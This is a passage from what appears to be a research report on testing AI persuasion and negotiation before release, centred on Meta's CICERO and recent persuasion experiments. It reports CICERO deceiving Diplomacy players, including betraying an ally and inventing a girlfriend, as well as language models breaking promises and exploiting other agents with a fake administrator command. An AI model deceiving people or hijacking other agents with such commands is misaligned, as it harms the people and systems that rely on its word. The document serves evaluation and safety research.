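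The released agents could only divide small piles of objects, so they were of little use to a fraudster. The training method can be applied more widely because it needs only a score to maximize. A lab that rewards its bargaining agent for good prices should expect the agent to discover similar tactics, and should look for them before release.

### How CICERO chose its moves and its words

CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game set in early twentieth-century Europe. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions, and anyone who gains 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so players rarely get far without support from others. But promises are not binding,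 so a player who has agreed to help may attack instead.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues divided the task between a planning engine that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them. Brown had withheld the code for an earlier program, but Meta would release this one.

The planner began with a model that predicted what people would do, given the board and the conversation so far. Such predictions are easy to exploit. As Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) explains, an opponent could write that they were glad the agent had agreed to leave Paris, and the agent might then leave, because people in the training games usually wrote such messages after a real agreement. The planner therefore shifted its predictions towards moves that would benefit whoever made them. In simplified form, it used this rule:

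probability of move *a* ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would make the move, *Q*(*a*) is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how close the prediction stays to human habit. Suppose a player has promised not to attack, people keep such promises 80% of the time, and attacking would be worth an extra 0.1 of the final score. The predicted chance of an attack rises from 20% to 40% if λ is 0.1, and to 88% if λ is 0.03. The planner repeated such calculations, updating its predictions of the players' moves each time, and then looked for the best response.

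The planner passed the result to the language model as an "intent", which contained the move CICERO planned to make and a move for the recipient of its message. The planner chose the recipient's move by considering the moves that player was likely to make and picking the one that was best for CICERO. It worked out new intents every time CICERO sent or received a message.

CICERO's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, less than twice the size of the full GPT-2. Meta trained it on text from the internet and then on messages from 40,408 games played on the website webDiplomacy. To connect words with moves, the researchers had another model label each training message with the moves it seemed to refer to. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with CICERO's plan when the language model was given the planned moves and the board, compared with 76% for a version given neither.

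Several filters then checked each message. A group of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how a message would change other players' moves and blocked it if those changes would leave CICERO worse off. Without that filter, CICERO might have told an opponent which territory it was about to attack.

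### The result over 40 games

Meta entered CICERO in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages between August and October 2022. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament.

CICERO's average score was 25.8%, which Meta described as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison makes the lead look a little larger than it was, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so CICERO's high score lowered its opponents' average. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%, and CICERO scored 1.8 times that. It was still an excellent result for a first attempt at playing against people in ordinary language.

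The league's five-minute limit on each round of negotiation probably helped conceal CICERO's mistakes. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that CICERO was in their games until the experiment was over. Bakhtin and colleagues feared that players would spoil the test by trying to identify the AI in order to attack it, as some people had in the team's earlier research. One player wondered after a game whether one of CICERO's accounts was a bot, but no message during play showed that anyone suspected it. The team later informed everyone and published conversations only with permission, which the Zurich researchers on Reddit did not arrange to do.

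### What Meta released

Meta gave inconsistent accounts of how open CICERO was. In *CICERO*, a newsroom announcement, Meta promised both the code and the models. Meta AI mentioned only the code in a longer post, and on another page it told readers to download the code but request access to the model. In *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, it directed them to GitHub for both.

CICERO was an open-weight release, although the terms varied from one part to another. A research team's copy of the repository, ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, includes Meta's licences and instructions for downloading the weights. The model files are encrypted, which may explain why one page told people to request access, but the instructions include the password. In a public question-and-answer session in December 2022, preserved under the name MetaAI_Official, Meta's researchers also confirmed that anyone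 could run CICERO on a private server.

| Part of CICERO | Who could get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the code | Anyone | MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use |
| Tools for displaying games and connecting to webDiplomacy | Anyone | A version of the AGPL, which requires people who share modified versions to share their code |
| Model weights | Anyone | Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use |
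| Games that CICERO played | Anyone | Includes conversations only with players who consented |
| Human games and messages used in training | Researchers whose proposals Meta accepted | Set by Meta |

The restriction on commercial use would deter an established company from building CICERO into a product, but not a fraudster, who is already breaking more serious laws.

Meta held back the training data to protect players' privacy. Players had written the messages to each other in private, and although webDiplomacy had removed names and other identifying details, Bakhtin and colleagues were concerned about any personal information that remained. Applicants for the data had to propose research on cooperation between people and AI. At least some outsiders obtained it, since researchers who later tested CICERO thanked Meta for access to more than 40,000 games. Restricting the data did not protect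 the messages completely, because anyone could download the model trained on them, and Bakhtin and colleagues noted that people can sometimes extract training data from a language model.

People who had the weights still needed access to opponents. In December 2022 a webDiplomacy user asked for the key needed to connect CICERO to the live site. In the forum thread *Requesting Key for Cicero?*, a contributor replied that Meta had not made its AI available to the public. The weights were in fact public, but the user still needed the site's permission to play people there automatically. A marketplace or messaging service could control automated bargaining in the same way, whether or not the agent's weights were public.

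### Did CICERO win by talking?

Meta had promoted CICERO as an agent that negotiates and persuades, but the league result did not show how much either skill contributed to its success. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used the released system to find out. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums for 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats.

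Copies of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, though, and would have won about 14 games by chance if all players had been equally good. The average number of supply centres at the end of a game shows CICERO's advantage more clearly. Playing Austria, CICERO averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0. For Turkey the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. For France, CICERO led by only one centre.

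To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each round of talks, then checked whether they changed those plans to follow a suggestion they received. About 8% of messages from both people and CICERO were attempts to persuade. Attempts to persuade people succeeded 21.1% of the time when they came from other people and 10.9% of the time when they came from CICERO. CICERO partly made up for this by sending more messages, about 205 per game for each copy compared with about 107 for each person.

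Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication they tried gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres, which could have been chance, while playing France rather than Russia gained it 2.8 centres. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO was good because it had seen many games and knew which moves to make. The evidence from human games supports this. The games among copies are more limited evidence, because a silent copy may do well against other copies but badly among people, who tend to distrust a neighbour that never replies.

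People also recognised CICERO more easily once they knew it might be present. Their guesses about who was a bot scored 0.58 after one turn and 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Meta's league it had gone unnoticed for 40 games, so it seems to have passed as human largely because nobody was looking for a machine. This is evidence for requiring bots to disclose themselves, although recognising a bot does not make someone immune to its arguments.

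### Did CICERO deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO's dialogue largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke with. Peter Park and colleagues (2024) rejected this in "AI deception", a survey of cases of AI systems misleading people. In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by claiming it had been on the phone with a girlfriend.

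Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues count any systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth as deception, whether or not the system intends it. Meta based its claim on how CICERO produced messages. The language model received the move the planner planned to make that turn, so a message about that move was usually true when CICERO sent it.

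The design still let CICERO mislead people in several ways. CICERO could change its plan after making a promise, and little in its design discouraged this. It used a λ of only 0.003 when choosing its own move, so that it could depart more freely from what its messages implied. In the earlier example, where people keep their promise 80% of the time, CICERO would break it for any gain above about 0.004 of the final score. Moves planned for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so promises about those turns did not reflect what the planner would choose when it reached them. The filter that blocked messages that would hurt CICERO's position also kept it from warning players it was about to attack. Intents did not cover statements about CICERO's own life, and a model that imitates human chat can easily invent personal details, such as a girlfriend.

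Using an automated count, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people did so to each other in 1.5% of theirs. These figures are rough because about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were errors. Yet people thought that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

Human players also admitted to lying to CICERO more often than to each other. The researchers reported 273 lies to CICERO and 45 to people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages that people sent. But people sent most of their messages to CICERO. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of player, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a much smaller relative difference but still a clear one.

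The charge of deception is therefore correct, but CICERO was not unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player. For a release decision, it matters more that its makers had tried to build an honest agent and believed they had largely succeeded. They had made its messages reflect its current plan, but had not made it act on those messages later. A lab testing its own agent would have to check whether it keeps its promises, as well as whether each message is true when sent.

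### General-purpose models take up the game

CICERO needed a large collection of human games, training on many processors and its own planner. Less than three years later, general-purpose language models could play the full game without any of these. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. With this software, a model of 24 billion parameters could finish a game for about $1, or on a home computer.

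Researchers tested a range of models as France in Diplomacy, in 20 games each, against six copies of a small open-weight model. OpenAI's o3 came first with a score of 41.2. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 40.6, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, scored 38.1. The margins of error were around three points, so o3, the best closed model, had no clear lead over either. Every opponent was a weak model, so these results don't show how the models would do against people.

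Prompts made a large difference. A small model won three of ten games with the basic instructions and nine of ten after the researchers told it, in increasingly forceful terms, to attack. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also describes research in which prompts turned models from cooperative to adversarial negotiators without retraining. A low score with ordinary instructions may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined user could get from the same weights.

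Another experiment began with all six rivals treating Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations, using a method the researchers assigned. A fake administrator's command worked best, with a success rate that Duffy and colleagues reported as 31%, compared with 11% for lies. Lies and apologies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was one of the two best persuaders.

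All the targets in this experiment were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so the ranking of methods may not hold for other models. It certainly need not hold for people, since the most effective prompt in the British study led by Hackenburg told the model to concentrate on facts. But a hospital's supplier may soon use its own AI agent, and an agent that is poor at persuading people could still exploit the supplier's agent with a fake command. A lab that tests its bargaining agent only on people would miss this risk.

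Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% to 51% across the models. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral but broke at least two-thirds of their promises to support another player's units. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models understood which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept.

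Some of the broken promises may have been due to incompetence rather than betrayal. The models in the main test had between 6% and 14% of their orders rejected as invalid, and they made errors especially often in support orders. The AI judge that scored the promises counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it could not distinguish deliberate betrayal from a mistake in writing an order. The rates of broken promises also can't be compared with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. For someone relying on the agent, a broken promise has the same effect whatever the reason.

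### What a narrow agent can tell us about a general one

Neither Meta's publications nor the later studies described here report anyone using CICERO to cheat or defraud people. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the researchers were not looking for misuse and a private copy would leave little trace. The recorded uses are harmless. ALLAN-DIP's version can advise human players on moves and messages, and Wongkamjan and colleagues could check Meta's claims only because they had the system. Expert players also learned from Diplodocus, a related program in the same repository that plays Diplomacy without conversation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets, and gave up areas that people would consider vital to seize ones that were easier to defend.

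A fraudster would have had little reason to use CICERO, because it could plan only on a Diplomacy board and its language model wrote mostly about armies and fleets. Eight days after Meta's announcement, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write a fraudulent email on request. CICERO's release thus seems to have added very little risk, but this was because the agent could do only one thing, so the release does not show that publishing negotiating agents is safe.

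Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that an agent that steers a conversation towards a goal could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone deployed the technology in the real world. Meta published the code under a licence that let anyone use it.

The method would still have been hard to apply to most kinds of persuasion. CICERO's planner depended on a clear score, a list of legal moves and records of thousands of games. An agent trying to win someone's trust has none of these. Supply contracts are closer to Diplomacy, because prices provide a score and a large buyer may have years of past negotiations on file. A lab should therefore consider whether others could adapt even a narrow bargaining agent to similar markets.

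A user can switch a general-purpose model from playing Diplomacy to haggling over rent or writing to a hesitant investor just by changing the prompt. CICERO was only modestly persuasive, but that is no reassurance about these models, because it used a small language model from 2022. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI more persuasive than expert human debaters.

The lesson from CICERO that applies to other agents is that an agent can gain a great deal through planning even if its messages are fairly unpersuasive. An agent that knows which supplier is short of cash, and which buyers would gain most from joining forces, could get excellent terms by making plain offers to the right people. Testing only its persuasiveness would underestimate its ability to negotiate. Meta could at least have published CICERO's language model and withheld the planner, which seems to account for most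 of its success. A general-purpose model uses the same weights for language and planning, so a lab cannot release one without the other.

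## Measuring how well a system persuades

Meta knew how many games CICERO had won, but other researchers had to run a separate experiment to find out how often people followed its suggestions. A lab needs similar evidence about its bargaining agent. To get it, the lab has to give people a chance to change their minds, then work out how much of the change the agent caused.

### The standard experiment

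In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign participants to a persuader or a control group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a later difference between the groups comes from the persuader or from chance.

A control group is needed because ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. Participants may answer more carefully the second time, or report a change because they think the researchers want one. In an active control group, participants also have a conversation, but about something unrelated. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' average changes. Researchers usually report it in percentage points, where one point is one step on the scale.

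Suppose a lab asks 800 hospital managers to rate their support for hospitals buying supplies jointly. Half then talk to the bargaining agent, which argues for joint buying, and their average rating rises from 45 to 58. The other half talk to it about gardening, and their average rises from 45 to 48. The estimated effect is 13 − 3 = 10 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is √(20²/400 + 20²/400), or about 1.4, so the true effect probably lies between 7 and 13 points. An average effect of 10 points could mean that every manager moved 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved 50 and the rest did not move.

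Comparing two AI models takes more people, because the difference between two persuaders is usually smaller than the effect of either. With the same spread of answers, the lab would need about 700 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 6,300 per model for a 1-point difference. At the earlier estimate of £2.80 a conversation, paying participants would cost about £3,900 for the first test and £35,000 for the second. A lab that tests each model on 100 people and finds no significant difference has learned little about whether its agent is more persuasive than the reference model.

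### AI against trained persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues used this design to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments, with the main analyses fixed in advance, and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three experiments covered ten questions of British policy. Participants typed to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were all hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

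The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to champion debaters. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned more per conversation the closer their persuasive effect came to the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
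| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 entrants over four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

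The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. The table slightly understates how far the gap narrowed, because the 4.6-point lead comes from a comparison that pools several experiments. Against the AI models in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

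A few people might persuade better than any machine even if the average person does not. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such people in the first two experiments and found none. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. The AI models were also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

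The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in an AI's side of the conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This suggests that AI's advantage came largely from supplying more information, true or not. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and because they restricted length and speed together, the experiment cannot show which restriction mattered more.

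A persuasion score depends on the test's settings as well as on the model. If a lab's test platform cuts replies to 50 words, the model may look no better than a good debater, but someone who downloads the weights can remove that limit.

### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up. Participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

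Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The AI's lead of 14.7p is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The stake was also small, at one pound, and the canvassers' experience may not have carried over fully to typed conversation. Still, the result shows that AI can change what people do with money, at least money they have just been given.

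An AI that changes opinions does not necessarily change actions, so behaviour is worth testing separately. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects on opinions and actions were uncorrelated, and conversations full of information did less to produce political action. For the donation experiment, they therefore told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, an approach that had worked better for changing actions.

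When participants were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

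How much this fading matters depends on the harm a lab is worried about. A fraudster needs a victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through, while a political campaign needs voters to stay convinced until polling day. A lab should measure the immediate effect in either case, and if the harm depends on lasting persuasion, it should also ask people again some weeks later.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

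Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion of every kind, while Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation in particular. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google had already published some of their results in the documents released with the model, so the study is also an example of a developer testing its own product.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Under explicit steering, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group used no AI and instead read a set of cards that made a one-sided case.

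The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, and could then donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their plan. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

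The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper. "Switched sides" covers people who initially opposed the position that the AI or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
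| Finance: staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up some of the bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. In finance, 65% of people switched under explicit steering and 35% switched with the cards, which gives odds of 1.87 and 0.54. The odds ratio was therefore 3.4, although people were less than twice as likely to switch under explicit steering.

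The AI had its largest effect in finance and its smallest in health, where without explicit steering it did no better than the cards. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually convincing. They were presented as reviews by other users, while the finance cards gave the opinions of analysts. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. A lab's conclusion about how persuasive the model is would therefore have depended on whether it tested health advice or investments.

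The effect on money was clear only in finance. Even there, people staked the bonus on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured. Some may have felt more confident because they had talked the plan through, rather than because the AI had persuaded them.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the experiments, not that the AI's own effect was larger or smaller in India.

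### Why manipulative tactics did not predict success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But 49% of people switched sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

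One likely reason is that ordinary argument accounted for most of the persuasion. Both versions of the model made a one-sided case and could respond to whatever a participant raised. If the amount of information is what persuades people, as the British experiments suggest, an appeal to guilt may add little.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

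The AI judge also measured tactics imprecisely. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include many borderline cases. Such errors make it harder to detect a real link between tactics and success.

Explicit steering did raise the share of people who switched sides in health, from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they could not tell whether manipulation caused the increase. Propensity therefore did not reliably predict efficacy, but the results do not show that manipulation never works.

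A lab should both count the manipulative tactics a system uses and run an experiment on how much it sways people, since neither test can replace the other. It should also run both tests with instructions that a fraudster might write.

### Why earlier studies found less

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The difference in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation so that studies with different scales can be combined, was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, AI leads by half a point, or by about two points at the top of the interval. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found a lead of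 eight points over laypeople.

The age of the models explains some of this discrepancy. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model it found was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The form of contact also differed. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply. One of the included studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), found that such messages do change attitudes. But an AI limited to one short message cannot answer objections or add thirty more claims.

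It is less clear that conversation itself helps. Hölbling and colleagues found AI relatively more persuasive in conversations once they adjusted for the topic and the model. But the same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and they warn that the analysis may fit too many factors to only 12 results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A possible explanation is that a conversation helps mainly when it is long enough for the AI to say much more than would fit in a leaflet.

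The choice of human comparison also matters. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one of its experiments, the "human persuasion" was a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot did no better than the advertisement. That comparison is useful to a political campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot would have done against a person typing in the same chat window.

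Experiments on elections have also produced smaller effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for one side of a ballot measure in Massachusetts. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes in 2024 (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points towards him, while people who talked to a chatbot on their own side hardly moved.

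Four points is less than a third of the effect that AI had in the British experiments. But the conversations were less than half as long, the models were older, and most Americans already had firm views about both candidates. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge. It was still larger than the usual effect of political advertising, and about a third of it remained more than a month later.

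The studies are therefore more compatible than they seem from their headlines. A single message from an old model is about as persuasive as one from a person, and a few minutes with a chatbot can shift some voters slightly. A current model with 15 minutes and no limit on what it writes can be more persuasive than experts on policy questions. The last result is the most relevant to an agent released now, so the meta-analysis is not good evidence that releasing a current model is safe.

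### Models persuading other models

Experiments with people take weeks, so developers would like a faster test in which one model tries to persuade another. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tried both methods on the same topics, so their results can be compared.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an experiment that recruited 8,913 people to discuss subjects such as nuclear power and gene editing with AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the model tried to move them towards the opposite side. Any movement in that direction counted as a success. The nine models with published results succeeded in 41% to 63% of conversations.

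These figures compare people's final ratings only with their own first ratings. Someone who starts at 2 out of 10 has much more room to go up than down, so some of these "successes" would probably have happened after a conversation about an unrelated topic. Between 15% and 28% of people moved the wrong way, depending on the model, which also suggests that many ratings shift for reasons unrelated to the argument. Without a control group, the success rates are not comparable with the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

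The laboratory then replaced the human participants with OpenAI's o4-mini, giving it starting opinions that matched the spread among the people. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 63.1% with people to 93.7% with o4-mini. On average, o4-mini was much easier to persuade than people, and the researchers warned against using models as direct stand-ins for people.

They also thought that the two tests showed a similar trend, which would make the cheaper, automated test useful for ranking models. The evidence for this is modest. Across the nine models that took both tests, the rank correlation is about 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Sonnet 4 came first in both and Qwen-2.5-72B came last. But GPT-4o ranked second at persuading o4-mini and second to last at persuading people. As a persuader, o4-mini did poorly against a copy of itself but came fourth with people. A lab relying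 on the automated test would have overestimated GPT-4o and underestimated o4-mini.

A lab that sets a threshold for persuasion needs a separate value for each kind of listener. The Shanghai researchers proposed an early warning for any model that succeeds more than 60% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded 60% when persuading people, but eight of ten models did when persuading o4-mini.

An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten newer models, which changed the listener's opinion in 82% to 99% of conversations. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied at 98.8%, so the test was too easy to show which was more persuasive. In a second test, the models had to persuade the listener to support or oppose a ballot measure. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 came last in the first test and first in the second. GPT-5.2 scored near the bottom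 in both, but it may have been reluctant to persuade rather than unable, since it had also refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Scores also depend heavily on the listener. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to hold its position under pressure. After the training, the same eight persuaders shifted its position by an average of 1.34 points, down from 3.56. An automated score therefore measures the persuader and listener together, and a lab that changes the listener cannot compare new scores with old ones.

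Simulated people can also distort the measurement of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with a role-playing model, the share of Gemini's replies that contained manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They thought this was mainly because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones.

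Automated tests can still help a lab compare successive versions of its agent, find prompts worth testing on people, and notice a sudden jump in ability during training. They are also the right test of how well the agent would persuade a supplier's AI agent, provided the model being persuaded in the test is one that suppliers use. But they cannot show how much the agent would persuade people, so a low score is not enough reason to skip the human experiment.

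### Choices in designing a test

The lab has to choose topics that resemble what users would do with its agent. Tests of political opinions would reveal something about a bargaining agent's general persuasiveness, but the DeepMind results suggest that it may not be equally persuasive about prices or investments. Results also depend on who takes part. In the British experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it. The lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Experienced hospital buyers might therefore resist the agent better than the general public, and the lab should test both groups if it intends to publish the weights.

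Evaluators can easily neglect the choice of test language. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers, and most of the participants in the meta-analysis came from English-speaking countries. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can use it in any language it has learned. The agent may be less fluent in Polish or Hindi than in English, but speakers of those languages may also have had less practice dealing with persuasive AI. Participants' pay would come to about £3,900 per language, so a lab could afford to test for a 3-point difference from the reference model in several languages.

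Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single session. But negotiations over a supply contract can last for weeks, and so can a scam in which the fraudster first befriends the victim. Repeated contact might build trust, or it might give people time to become suspicious and ask a colleague for advice. A lab could invite the same participants back several times and measure their views after each conversation. This costs more, and some participants drop out, which can bias the result if those who dislike the agent leave first.

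The lab also needs a comparison group that matches its question. Comparing the agent with an unrelated chat shows whether it persuades at all, and comparing it with human negotiators shows whether its ability is unusual. To estimate what publication would add, the lab has to compare the agent with the reference model. It should put equal effort into the prompts for both and set the same limit on reply length. Otherwise the result may reflect a better prompt, which anyone could copy, rather than better weights.

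Participants' expectations can also affect how persuasive a system appears in a test. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. If participants know that the agent works for the other side, its measured effect may be smaller than it would be on people who think they are talking to a neutral adviser.

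Realistic tests often require some deception of participants, which raises an ethical problem. Akbulut and colleagues let participants believe that the charities, funds and supplements were real. An ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and participants afterwards watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it. Such precautions are especially important in tests involving false claims or bad investments. The British follow-up found traces of an AI's influence after most of a year, so a lab cannot assume that the effects of a misleading conversation will fade without a correction.

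The stakes in a persuasion experiment have to stay small, even if participants are carefully debriefed. A lab should therefore not treat the result as an upper limit on what the agent could do to the lonely, confused or indebted people a fraudster might target.

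## Measuring negotiation and coalition-building

A persuasion test measures how far a bargaining agent can move someone's opinion, but getting a good contract also depends on knowing what to ask for, what to give up and when to walk away. CICERO did well at the game Diplomacy even though human players took few of its suggestions. A lab therefore has to test bargaining separately, in exchanges where both sides have something to gain or lose.

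### What a bargaining test records

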